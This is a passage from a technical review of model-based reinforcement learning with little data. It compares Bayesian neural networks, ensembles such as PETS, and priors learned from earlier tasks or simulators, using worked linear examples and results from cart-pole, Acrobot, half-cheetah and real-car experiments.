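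The network can also make the opposite error and treat what it has not yet learned as noise. The gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose one transition has an error of 0.01 and another an error of 0.5, and the predicted standard deviations match these errors. The gradient is then 100 for the first transition and 2 for the second, so training concentrates on what the network already predicts well. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine wave with very little noise. Training on squared error found the right curve within 100,000 updates, while training on the likelihood had still not found it after ten million. On a dataset of physical motion, the transitions that the network treated as noisy were the most important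 ones, because they recorded the interactions that were hard to predict.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each transition's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, holding that factor constant when computing gradients. At $\beta = 0.5$, the two transitions in the example produce equally large gradients for the mean. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the optimisation problem once they trained until the mean had converged, and they recommend fitting the variance afterwards, on data that the mean has not seen. One cart-pole episode provides little data for this. Setting aside five transitions gives 20 numbers for estimating the noise, all from the same short trajectory. When the noise level is roughly known, fixing it is safer than estimating it.

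Confusing noise with ignorance matters because the agent should react to them in opposite ways. Chua, Calandra and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a single network with a variance output represents noise but not ignorance, and that mistaking noise for ignorance makes the agent explore the wrong places. The reverse mistake is at least as harmful after one episode. An agent that mistakes its own ignorance for noise treats the untried part of the state space as unavoidably risky, stays away, and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

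### A long search against a poor model

Deep PILCO ran its full policy search after the first episode too, which leaves a lot of room for model exploitation. In the linear example, suppose the agent looks for the policy $u = Kx$ that minimizes the expected square of the next state. If it uses only the posterior mean, it chooses $u = 2.5x$, which the model predicts will bring the state to zero in one step. On the real system, that policy multiplies the state by 2.25 each step, so a state of 0.1 grows to 5.8 after five steps.

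| What the policy search uses | Chosen policy | Real change in the state per step | Estimated $b$ after a second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean only | $u = 2.5x$ | × 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field posterior | $u = 1.4x$ | × 1.70 | 0.50 |
| Exact posterior | $u = -0.17x$ | × 0.92 | 0.30 |

The exact posterior makes the search cautious because it allows a wide range of values for $b$, which gives any policy far from the one that collected the data a large expected cost. The mean-field posterior places too much probability on the wrong sign, and the state diverges almost as quickly as it does with no posterior. The mean-field policy is somewhat less extreme, but either policy would make a robot fall over.

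Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound for a model fitted to a single batch of data. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy found in the model, $\pi'$ any other policy and $J$ the expected total cost on the real system. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\mathrm{search}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{\mathrm{model}}.$$

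Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{search}}$ is the shortfall of the policy search within the model, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the model's average error on the kind of data it was fitted to, and $H$ depends on the range of costs and the time horizon. The factor $c(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data, $c(\pi)$ is at least 100. If a policy visits pairs that never occur in the data, $c(\pi)$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, and they consider the bad case likely in practice because a model can badly underestimate the cost of regions with few data.

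### What a second episode can repair

The damage is usually temporary, because running the bad policy collects the missing data. In the linear example, a second episode with $u = 2.5x$ gives $a + 2.5b = 2.25$. Together with $a - 0.4b = 0.8$ from the first episode, this gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The last column of the table above shows the estimate of $b$ after a second episode that contributes as much data as the first. The reckless policies recover the true value. The cautious policy gets the right sign but an estimate of only 0.30, because it stays close to what the agent has already tried. Caution therefore makes the first failure less severe but slows learning.

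Ross and Bagnell turn this into an algorithm. In every round, half of the new data comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, and the model is refitted to all the data collected. Their guarantee then no longer depends on $c(\hat\pi)$, because the data now includes the states the learned policies visit. It still depends on $c(\pi')$, so the exploration distribution has to cover the states that a good policy visits. The guarantee also builds up over many rounds, and is weak for the second round.

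The repair fails if there is no second episode, as when the agent only ever has a fixed batch of recorded data. It also fails if a second episode is too dangerous. A simulated cart-pole can fall 100 times without harm, but a wrong dose given to a patient cannot be taken back. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, a 2020 paper on linear systems, addresses this danger by starting with a controller already known to keep the system stable, adding random noise to its actions, and switching to the learned controller only when the estimates are accurate enough to be safe. Vignola and colleagues return permanently to the initial controller if the state grows past a set limit. The cart-pole swing-up has no such controller at the start, because the agent is still trying to learn a policy that can hold the pole upright.

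A subtler failure occurs when the data collected under a policy match the predictions of a wrong model. Suppose that the cost is the square of the state plus the square of the action, and that the agent has estimated $a = 1.31$ and $b = 0.80$. The best policy for those values is $u = -1.04x$, which the model predicts will shrink the state by a factor of 0.48. On the real system, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the policy shrinks the state by the same factor. Every further episode therefore agrees with the model, and the agent never learns that $u = -0.78x$ would reduce the cost by 5%.

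Whether such an error matters depends on the cost function. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), it doesn't matter in a linear system if no invisible change in the coefficients alters the best policy. Vignola and colleagues extend this condition to problems whose cost function doesn't penalize actions. The best policy for the one-variable system is then $u = -(a/b)x$, and the invisible errors around it multiply $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which doesn't change the policy, so a short random warm-up followed by ordinary refitting is enough. When actions are penalized, the agent may need to keep adding noise. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) likewise finds that data from a fixed, nearly optimal policy can lack the information needed to improve it, and that adding a probing signal restores that information.

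### Better data from the first episode

Random actions are a sensible default but not the most informative choice. The 2022 survey of control theory describes sinusoidal inputs, adapted as data arrives, that identify a linear system with fewer samples than random noise. It also reports that, for the same total number of transitions, many short trajectories can be more informative than a few long ones. If the system is easy to reset, it may be better to split the 25 transitions into five runs of five steps from different starting points, including some with the pole upright. That would also address the coverage problem, which random pushes from the hanging position do not.

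Once a model exists, the agent can choose actions for the information they provide. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) add an exploration bonus to the reward. The bonus equals the information gain, the entropy-based measure that Depeweg and colleagues used to choose training data. They prove that it fades to zero as the agent becomes certain about the system. A bonus based on prediction error does not fade in a noisy region. An earlier method, VIME, computed the information gain one step ahead with a variational BNN. Later methods plan several steps ahead, mostly with ensembles.

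For the linear model, the information gain from one transition is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + v/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the epistemic variance of the prediction. After the first episode with $u = -0.4x$, the exact posterior gives a gain at $x = 1$ of 0.02 for repeating $u = -0.4$, 0.42 for $u = -1$ and 1.03 for $u = 1$, the action furthest from the old policy. A single transition with $u = 1$ moves the estimate of $b$ from −0.27 to 0.40 on average, more than any number of further transitions with the old policy could. The mean-field posterior gives a gain of 0.12 for both $u = -1$ and $u = 1$, so an agent using it has no reason to prefer $u = 1$.

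Information gain is therefore only as reliable as the posterior used to compute it, and before the first transition the model has just its prior. Under the prior in the example, the gain depends only on the magnitude of the state and action, so the best approach in the first episode is to take large, varied actions within safety limits. Both Gal and colleagues and Chua and colleagues left uncertainty-directed exploration to future work.

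### Better starting assumptions

When the prior determines most of the prediction, the easiest improvement is a better prior. One option, already used in PILCO, is to predict the change in the state instead of the next state, which adds almost no computation. In the linear example, this moves the centre of the prior on $a$ from 0 to 1. The estimates from the uninformative first episode become $a = 0.83$ and $b = 0.07$, and the prediction at $x = 1$ and $u = -1$ improves from 0.96 to 0.76. The sign of $b$ is now right, though its size is about a seventh of the true value. The standard deviation stays at 0.57 because the data is no more informative than before. Most physical systems move only a little between control steps, so "no change" is a much better guess than "the next state is zero".

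Physical knowledge about the action helps more, because the action's effect tends to be hard to identify from the first episode. If the agent knew that $b = 0.5$, it could infer $a = 1$ from the observed factor of 0.8. Partial knowledge can also be enough. Vignola and colleagues show that when actions carry no penalty, the agent needs to know only the directions in which its actions can move the state, not how far, and they illustrate this on a cart-pole.

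*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) builds such knowledge into a BNN transition model. Its method, SIMPEL, takes its prior from a simulator, here the bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. The task was to park a small race car in episodes of 100 steps, with no earlier data. On the real car, the policy trained with this prior drove close to the target in episode 1 and parked almost perfectly by episode 10. Without the prior, the car did not move in episode 1, and in episode 10 it drove away from the target. This comparison gives unusually direct evidence about the first episode, and it shows that a model that starts badly may still fail after nine more episodes.

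A physical prior needs standard deviations wide enough to cover its likely errors. Suppose that rough physics suggests $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. After the uninformative first episode, the prediction is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the true value of 0.5 is well within range. If someone has mixed up the direction of the motor and set the prior mean to $b = -0.3$ with the same standard deviation, the prediction is 0.98, still with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the true value is three standard deviations away. The vague prior's mean prediction was just as wrong, but its standard deviation was large enough to make the true value plausible.

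## One new episode for a network trained on earlier tasks

A better prior can come from earlier tasks as well as from physics. A laboratory may have data from other robots of the same design, and a hospital has records of earlier patients with the same disease. If the new robot or patient differs from the earlier ones in only a few respects, the network has to learn only those differences from the first episode.

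### A few hidden numbers per task

A hidden-parameter Markov decision process describes a family of tasks that share the same states, actions and rewards. Each task $b$ also has a short vector of parameters $w_b$, such as the masses and lengths of a robot's links, which stays fixed throughout the task. The agent never observes $w_b$, but it knows when one task ends and the next begins. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) set out the idea using Gaussian processes, and stressed that the aim is to perform well on the new task, not just to identify it.

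Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the Gaussian processes with a single BNN that takes the hidden parameters as extra inputs:

$$s' \approx f(s, a, w_b; W) + \epsilon, \qquad w_b \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_w, \Sigma_b).$$

The tasks share the weights $W$, and each task has its own five numbers in $w_b$ to capture how it differs from the others. The earlier Gaussian process version used a sum of learned functions, each multiplied by a hidden parameter. It therefore could not represent a parameter whose effect changes with the state. It also needed data from the same states and actions in every training task, which is impossible to arrange with patients.

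The linear example from the previous section shows how earlier tasks help. Data collected with $u = -0.4x$ determined only that $a - 0.4b = 0.8$. Now suppose earlier tasks have shown that $a$ is always 1, while $b$ varies from task to task with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.3. The same episode then gives an estimate of 0.46 for $b$. For the untried push at $x = 1$ and $u = -1$, the model predicts 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the true value is 0.5. With the vague prior, it predicted 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.57. The same episode is more useful here because only $b$ is unknown.

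For a new task, Killian and colleagues' method goes like this:

1. Draw a starting value of $w_b$ from its prior.
2. Run one exploratory episode on the real system.
3. Adjust $w_b$ to fit the new transitions, with the network's weights fixed.
4. Adjust the weights with $w_b$ fixed, and alternate between small updates of the two.
5. Simulate 500 episodes with the fitted model and train a policy on them.

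They fitted the model by α-divergence minimisation, as Depeweg and colleagues had, with α at or just below 0.5. The updates have to be small, or the network learns to ignore either the hidden parameters or the state.

The experiments covered three families of tasks. In a navigation task, a point moves around a square to reach a goal, and a hidden switch reverses the effect of every action, moves a wall and changes the wind. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links, and the hidden parameters are the links' masses and lengths. The third task is to choose a drug treatment every five days for a simulated HIV patient, whose physiology depends on 22 hidden parameters.

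After one exploratory episode, the method had an optimal policy in all three families. A BNN trained from scratch on the same episode did not learn a good policy for navigation or HIV, and it needed a second episode on Acrobot. A BNN trained on the pooled earlier data without hidden parameters failed on navigation, where a single model has to average two opposite effects. This second BNN had as much earlier data as the successful method, so the gain came from identifying the agent's current task.

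Most of the training data came from the earlier tasks. Killian and colleagues trained the network on 500 episodes from each earlier task, and there were two, eight or five of these depending on the domain. For HIV, with five earlier patients and 200 steps per episode, that is 500,000 transitions, compared with 200 from the new patient.

In the navigation task, the model's variance was three times larger in a region that the agent had not visited in tasks of the current type, although it had often been there in tasks of the other type. The variance should be larger there, but it could still be too small.

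### Adapting inside the only episode

This method does not score the agent's exploratory episode, but for a patient, the first course of treatment matters as much as any other. In *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019) therefore gave every method one episode of the new task and scored all of it. They used the same three families, with 12 hidden variables for HIV. Their BNN baseline was Killian and colleagues' method restricted to that one episode. It fine-tuned the pretrained BNN every 10 steps and trained a policy on simulated episodes between updates, using the same total number of simulated episodes as the original.

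Their own method, SEPT, does all its policy training beforehand:

1. A probing policy acts for the first few steps (two for navigation, five for Acrobot and eight for HIV).
2. An encoder network turns this short trajectory into an estimate of the hidden variables.
3. A single policy, which takes the estimate as an input, controls the rest of the episode without further training.

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. It compresses a trajectory into a few numbers, and a second network reconstructs the trajectory from them. The probing policy's reward is the autoencoder's training objective, so the policy learns to produce trajectories that the autoencoder can model well. SEPT does not simulate the system at any stage.

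The table gives averages over 200 test episodes for navigation and 100 for Acrobot. An unsolved episode counts as 50 steps in navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

| Method | Steps, navigation | Steps, Acrobot | Total reward, Acrobot | Computing time per episode, Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true hidden parameters | 12 | 88 | −17.1 | 0.09 s |
| SEPT | 20 | 100 | −23.1 | 0.12 s |
| One policy trained on the hardest tasks | 49 | 91 | −17.5 | 0.10 s |
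| Policy adapted by one gradient step | 49 | 99 | −20.1 | 0.10 s |
| One policy trained on all tasks | 49 | 114 | −22.2 | 0.09 s |
| BNN, with a policy trained during the episode | 34 | 169 | −50.6 | 2,800 s |

In navigation, the BNN clearly beat the simple baselines, because no fixed policy can work when the same action has opposite effects in different tasks. On Acrobot it came last, well behind a policy that did not adapt. On HIV its reward was orders of magnitude below that of the fixed policies, though Yang and colleagues could complete only three runs of it.

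The paper attributes the Acrobot result to two demands on the BNN method, which has to learn while acting and has to learn a model of the whole family of systems. A policy that interpolates between tasks avoids both demands when the dynamics change smoothly with the hidden parameters.

### Whether the model or the policy training was at fault

The two explanations call for different remedies, and Yang and colleagues did not test them separately. The best available evidence is a result they quote for direct policy transfer, a 2018 method that uses a pretrained BNN only to estimate the hidden parameters and passes the estimate to a policy trained in advance. Its mean reward on Acrobot was −27.7, which is 10.6 below that of the policy that knows the true parameters. The BNN baseline is 33.5 below that policy, so about two thirds of its shortfall disappears when the policy is trained before the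 episode and a BNN still does the inference. This fraction is rough because the −27.7 comes from another paper's experiments.

Policy training seems to matter less in navigation. Direct policy transfer must have needed over 30 steps, because SEPT needed 20 and was more than 10 steps faster. That is close to the BNN baseline's 34, even though direct policy transfer had its policy ready in advance. The BNN baseline was more likely slowed by late identification of the hidden switch, since it updates its model only every 10 steps and a policy given the switch's value has almost finished by step 10.

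Killian and colleagues' results also suggest that the model was usually adequate, because the same kind of BNN supported an optimal policy once it had a full episode and time to train. Whether it is adequate after 10 or 20 steps remains unknown. An experiment could test this by pausing the episode at each update, training a policy to convergence on the current model, and recording the model's prediction error.

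Training the policy from scratch probably accounts for most of the loss on Acrobot, but the HIV result doesn't show how much of the loss there came from policy training. The method would be too slow for a real system anyway, since an episode of 169 steps took 2,800 seconds, or about 17 seconds per step. Acrobot is also a poor test of the benefits of a transition model, because a single well-chosen policy did nearly as well there as one that knew the true parameters.

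### A prior over weights from five earlier tasks

Hidden parameters are one way to carry knowledge between tasks, and learning the prior over the network's weights is another. The linear example shows why the posterior of one BNN fitted to all the earlier data is a poor choice for this prior, though it is the obvious one.

Suppose $a$ is always 1, and ten earlier tasks have values of $b$ spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each task gives 25 transitions with random actions of typical size 1 and noise of 0.5. If we fit a single $b$ to all 250 transitions, we get 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is a precise estimate of the average task, but the next task will not be the average one. If its true value is 0.7, the two priors lead to very different results after one episode:

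| Prior for $b$ | Estimate after one episode | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior from pooled data, 0.5 ± 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 6 standard deviations |
| Spread between tasks, 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.4 standard deviations |

A prior for new tasks should therefore describe how tasks differ. That spread is hard to estimate from a few tasks. With five, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35%.

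PACOH-RL, the method of Bhardwaj, Rothfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Task Generalization via Probabilistic Model-based Meta Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by keeping a distribution over priors. Let $\phi$ be the means and variances of a Gaussian prior over the weights, $n$ the number of earlier tasks and $m$ the number of transitions in each. The distribution is

$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi) \propto \mathcal{P}(\phi)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm} + 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln Z(\phi, D_i)\Big).$$

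$Z(\phi, D_i)$ measures how well networks drawn from the prior $\phi$ predict the data from task $i$, and the hyper-prior $\mathcal{P}$ is a broad starting distribution over priors. The combined weight on the data is $n/(\sqrt{nm}+1)$, or roughly $\sqrt{n/m}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks only doubles it. With few tasks, the hyper-prior dominates and the candidate priors remain different from one another. PACOH-RL uses three candidate priors and fits three networks under each. Its training rule pulls the networks towards high posterior probability and pushes them apart so they do not all converge to the same solution.

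The real-world test used a small remote-controlled car, which had to spin round and park in reverse about two metres away. Bhardwaj and colleagues could change its tyres, weight and motor mode, which gave 24 settings. They learned the prior from four minutes of driving in each of five settings, or about 36,000 transitions at 30 steps per second. The new setting was one of the most difficult, with the motor in fast mode, 0.2 kg of extra weight and the tyres with the least grip.

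PACOH-RL reached high returns within the first few episodes and learned a nearly optimal policy within 20, using less than two minutes of driving, or fewer than 3,600 transitions. The baseline, a version of Chua and colleagues' ensemble method without the learned prior, did clearly worse on average over three runs. It also lacked the 20 minutes of earlier driving, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that data from the benefit of the Bayesian method.

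Simulated tasks better separate the benefit of modelling uncertainty from that of earlier training, because one competitor, GrBAL, learned from the same earlier tasks but does not model epistemic uncertainty. It learns initial weights that adapt quickly. With 20 earlier tasks, GrBAL often stopped improving early, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted those tasks. Modelling uncertainty also helped with exploration. When rewards were sparse, a planner that assumed the best outcome within the BNN's confidence region collected considerably more reward than one that did not.

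### A prior over functions from a simulator

Collecting data from several earlier tasks is itself expensive, and a rough simulator can take its place, as it did for the race car in the previous section. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, put the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their method, SIM-FSVGD, assumes that the real transition function is a simulator plus a smooth error:

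$$h(x) = g(x, \phi) + \tilde{h}(x), \qquad \phi \sim p(\phi), \quad \tilde{h} \sim \mathrm{GP}(0, k).$$

Here $x$ is a state and action, $g$ is the simulator, and $\phi$ holds physical constants that are known only within a range. The Gaussian process $\tilde h$ covers whatever the simulator leaves out. Each training step works like this:

1. Choose a random set of states and actions.
2. Run the simulator on them with many random draws of $\phi$, and add a random draw of $\tilde h$ to each result.
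3. Summarise the results by their mean and covariance.
4. Move each of several networks towards outputs that are likely under this Gaussian and agree with the real transitions, and push the networks' outputs apart.

In a toy problem with two data points from a sine curve, the BNN informed by a simulator gave an accurate fit with sensible uncertainty. The same BNN without the simulator did not find the sine shape. On a pendulum and a race car, the informed BNN had much better test likelihoods when data was scarce, and the advantage shrank as data accumulated. Leaving out the Gaussian process term made the results worse.

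In a parking task on a real car, similar to the one above, 20 episodes of 100 steps gave 2,000 transitions, or about 67 seconds of driving. The BNN with the simulator-informed prior needed about half as many episodes as the same BNN without the simulator. This comparison isolates the effect of the prior better than the one in PACOH-RL, because only the prior changed. The simulator ignored tyre slip, which matters here because the manoeuvre usually makes the car drift.

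Hoffman, Li and colleagues (2025) applied SIM-FSVGD to Spot, a commercial four-legged robot with an arm, in *Learning More With Less*. The state has 12 variables and the action has six, and the robot's built-in controller is secret. Their simulator was a simple model of the robot's motion with 24 uncertain constants. They trained policies to move the gripper along an ellipse and a helix, using models fitted to between 1,000 and 5,000 transitions.

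At 2,000 transitions, the tracking error on the ellipse was 147% higher with the uninformed BNN than with the informed one, and 153% higher with the simple motion model alone, even after Hoffman and colleagues had fitted its constants to the data. The uninformed BNN still had a larger error with 5,000 transitions than the informed one had with 1,000, so adding the prior helped more than collecting five times as much data. At 1,000 transitions, the informed BNN and the fitted motion model had similar test likelihoods, but the BNN produced better policies, which is evidence against using likelihood to choose a model.

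The data was less scarce than it looks. Hoffman and colleagues drew the training transitions at random from longer joystick recordings, so the sample covers more of the state space than the same number of consecutive steps would. They also used real data to choose plausible ranges for the 24 constants.

### Tasks that arrive one after another

A robot in service meets its tasks one after another, so its prior has to be updated as they arrive. *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents VBLRL, a method that keeps two BNNs, both fitted by mean-field variational inference. The first learns from every task so far. When a new task arrives, the agent copies the first network's means and variances into the second, which then learns from the new task alone.

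The tests used simulated robots, with gravity or the robot's body parts changed between tasks. Each task lasted 100 iterations, which is at least 10,000 transitions for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. This is much more data than one episode, but the return at the start of each task shows how much the prior helps before the task's own data has had much effect. The table gives average returns at the start and end of training for the tasks with varying gravity.

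| Robot | BNN from scratch | One BNN shared by all tasks | VBLRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −84 → −40 | 127 → 170 | 161 → 227 |
| Hopper | 19 → 20 | 230 → 286 | 268 → 333 |
| Walker | 4 → 210 | 218 → 269 | 249 → 334 |

On all three robots, VBLRL started a new task with a higher return than the BNN trained from scratch reached by the end of it. The shared BNN, adapted from Killian and colleagues' method, also started well, so most of the initial advantage comes from having earlier data in any form.

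Fu and colleagues expect the first BNN's distribution to converge to the true distribution over tasks. The pooled-data example gives a reason to doubt this, because a posterior over one set of weights narrows around the average task as data accumulates. The new data can outweigh a prior that is too narrow when there are 10,000 transitions per task, but 25 transitions could not.

### When the new task lies outside the family

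All these methods assume that the new task resembles the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the prior can lead to confident but wrong predictions, like the one with the reversed motor in the previous section. In the first linear example, the agent has learned that $a$ is always 1, but a new task could have $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.0$. Under the policy $u = -0.4x$, the state still shrinks by a factor of 0.8, so the data looks like data from a familiar task with $b = 0.5$. For the untried push, the model again predicts 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.19, but the true value is now 0.2. With 100 times as much data from the same policy, the prediction is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the true value is 12 standard deviations away. With the vague prior, the standard deviation would have stayed at about 0.56.

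*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) learns a Gaussian prior from earlier systems and updates it with a formula on a short trajectory from a new one. The prior's covariance sets how strongly the estimate shrinks towards the prior mean. In Gaussian models of this kind with a known noise level, the posterior covariance depends on which states and actions the agent visited, not on how well the predictions matched the observed transitions. The model is therefore as confident on a task unlike the earlier ones as on a familiar one, if the agent visits the same states and actions.

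A different policy can expose the error. In the example, the agent's best policy after the first episode is about $u = -1.85x$, which the model predicts will multiply the state by 0.15. In reality it multiplies the state by $-0.65$. No single value of $b$ fits both episodes, so a method that adjusts only the hidden parameter cannot correct the error. Killian and colleagues also adjust the network's weights, which can correct it, but they warn that an overly flexible BNN can overfit its first few tasks and then adapt poorly to a very different one.

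For systems with finitely many states, Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps on which the agent behaves poorly. The bound is proportional to a quantity $d_\pi$, which is larger when the prior is worse. It is the smallest $d$ for which the prior gives a probability of at least $e^{-d}$ to models within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d$ from the true one. If that probability is 5%, $d_\pi$ is 3. If it is one in a million, $d_\pi$ is about 14, and the bound allows between four and five times as many bad steps. If the prior gives no probability to models near the true one, the bound provides no guarantee.

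Researchers have hardly tested the dangerous case, in which the new task differs greatly from the earlier ones and there is too little data to correct the prior. Yang and colleagues tested Acrobot with masses and lengths changed by up to 0.35, only slightly beyond the 0.3 used in training. Fu and colleagues tried a larger change, in which a robot arm learned ten skills in turn, such as reaching, pushing and closing a drawer. VBLRL still beat a BNN trained from scratch, but each skill came with 150 iterations of data, enough to correct a poor prior.

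The remedies all loosen the prior. In SIM-FSVGD, the variance of the Gaussian process term sets how much simulator error the prior allows, and someone has to choose it before seeing much real data. *MetaKoopman* (2026), a method designed for shifts between training and test conditions, learns a prior from earlier tasks and adapts with a tempering step that changes the relative weight of the prior and the new data. In the pooled-data example, cutting the prior's weight to a tenth moves the estimate of $b$ from 0.52 to 0.60 and brings the true value of 0.7 within 1.4 standard deviations. The same cut would discard useful information on a task that does belong to the family, and the agent can seldom tell from one short episode whether the task belongs.

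## Ensembles and deterministic networks on half-cheetah and Acrobot

Training several ordinary networks separately also produces several plausible transition functions, and disagreement between them suggests that data is missing. The best-known method of this kind is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. PETS has no distribution over weights, and it has no policy because it plans its actions again at every step.

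### Five networks and a planner

PETS works like this:

1. Run one episode of random actions.
2. Make five datasets, each by drawing as many transitions as the agent has recorded, with replacement. Train one network on each. Every network outputs a mean and a variance for the change in each state variable.
3. At the current real state, draw several hundred action sequences at random.
4. For each sequence, start 20 copies of the current state (particles) and assign each one to a network. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from its network's Gaussian.
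5. Score each sequence by its total reward, averaged over the particles. Draw new sequences close to the best ones, and repeat steps 4 and 5 a few times.
6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state, and return to step 3. At the end of the episode, return to step 2 with the enlarged dataset.

Each network's variance is meant to represent noise in the system, and disagreement between networks is meant to represent uncertainty from limited data. Training controls the variance only near the data. Elsewhere, Chua and colleagues sometimes saw it fall to zero or explode, so they limited it to the range found on the training data. With that limit, only disagreement between networks can indicate that a state is unfamiliar.

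Resampling creates some of the disagreement. Suppose the agent has 200 transitions and only one shows the pole near upright. Each network has a 37% chance of training without that transition, and the chance that all five train on it is about 10%, so their predictions will usually differ in that region. Where the agent has no data, resampling has no effect, and any disagreement comes from the networks' random starting weights.

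Chua and colleagues tried two ways of assigning particles to networks. In TS1, each particle switches to a random network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole rollout. In the earlier example of a constant unknown bias, TS∞ corresponds to following one function throughout and TS1 to drawing a new error at each step, so TS1 gives a much narrower spread after 25 steps. If the real system has no noise, TS1 produces scatter that no real run would show, while still understating how far off the whole prediction may be. Frauenknecht and colleagues show this excess scatter on a one-dimensional random walk, where TS1 rollouts spread much more widely than the system itself.

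### Four kinds of model

The tests used four simulated tasks: the cart-pole swing-up, reaching and pushing with a seven-joint robot arm, and half-cheetah, the two-legged runner, which has 17 state variables and six actions. Chua and colleagues crossed four kinds of model with several ways of simulating trajectories. Overall, the models ranked as follows:

| Rank | Networks | Each network predicts |
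|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five | A Gaussian |
| 2 | One | A Gaussian |
| 3 | Five | A single value |
| 4 | One | A single value |

PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 episodes on every task. On half-cheetah it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and eight times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic, a more efficient model-free method. An earlier method with one deterministic network performed far worse than PETS by the end of training.

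Much of the benefit of modelling uncertainty seems to arise while the networks are training, not only when they are used for planning. The simulated robots move without random noise, yet one network with a variance output did better than five without. Chua and colleagues also found that their choice of method for simulating trajectories made only a minor difference, even though one method followed the average prediction and ignored the spread.

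These results come from a hundred half-cheetah episodes of 1,000 steps, or 100,000 transitions, which is 400 times as many as ten cart-pole episodes provide. On the cart-pole, the smallest task, a Gaussian process with moment matching slightly outperformed PETS, which uses an ensemble of Gaussian networks. The learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, so they would not show a later collapse in performance.

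Chua and colleagues also tried training a policy by sending gradients through the ensemble, but this was not effective. They suspected that the cause was the chaotic gradients Parmas and colleagues had described. PETS is therefore evidence that an ensemble is good enough for planning when the planner can correct itself at every step, which demands less of the model than training a policy on simulated episodes.

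### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Frauenknecht and colleagues list the PETS ensemble among Bayesian neural networks. In *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Okada and Taniguchi (2019) argue for this classification. Training a network finds a peak of the posterior, or a point near one, so a set of trained networks can approximate the posterior as a few equally weighted points. Different networks can find different peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. They still call the approximation "incompletely Bayesian". Chua and colleagues present ensembles as a simpler alternative to approximate Bayesian inference.

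The objection to ensembles is that nothing in the training makes the networks' spread match the posterior's. How well the two match depends heavily on the details, as the linear example with data from $u = -0.4x$ shows. That data determines only $a - 0.4b = 0.8$. Suppose each member of the ensemble is a linear model whose starting coefficients come from the prior, and gradient descent fits it to its own resampled data. Gradient descent changes the coefficients only in the direction that the data constrains, so each member keeps its random starting value in the other direction. For the untried push at $x = 1$ and $u = -1$, the members predict 0.97 on average with a standard deviation of 0.57, almost the same as the exact posterior.

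If the members are trained to convergence with the usual penalty on large weights, the penalty erases the effect of their random starting values, and they all end up with nearly the same coefficients. The standard deviation falls to 0.12, which puts the true value of 0.5 almost four standard deviations from the prediction. This may have happened in Hoang and Ngo's toy problem.

Some researchers have tried to make ensembles more Bayesian. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 networks independently, gives each the same prior probability and then reweights them. This is Bayesian inference over only 100 candidates, so it can't help if they are all wrong about the same untried action. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025) keeps the PETS planner but trains its five networks with particle methods, which treat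 the networks as samples from the posterior and push them apart.

On the arm-pushing task, with 5,000 transitions, the plain ensemble averaged a reward of −69, and the five particle methods scored between −45 and −62. On the cart-pole, all six methods scored about 196, within two points of each other. On half-cheetah, after 400,000 transitions, the particle methods scored between 3,600 and 6,185, and the plain ensemble scored 5,394. The arm-pushing result suggests that making the networks differ from each other helps when data is limited, but Kaur ran the arm-pushing and half-cheetah experiments only twice. Caron and colleagues compared ensembles with full-posterior models, including Gaussian processes, as guides for exploration, and found the full-posterior models only marginally better.

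### Dropout on half-cheetah

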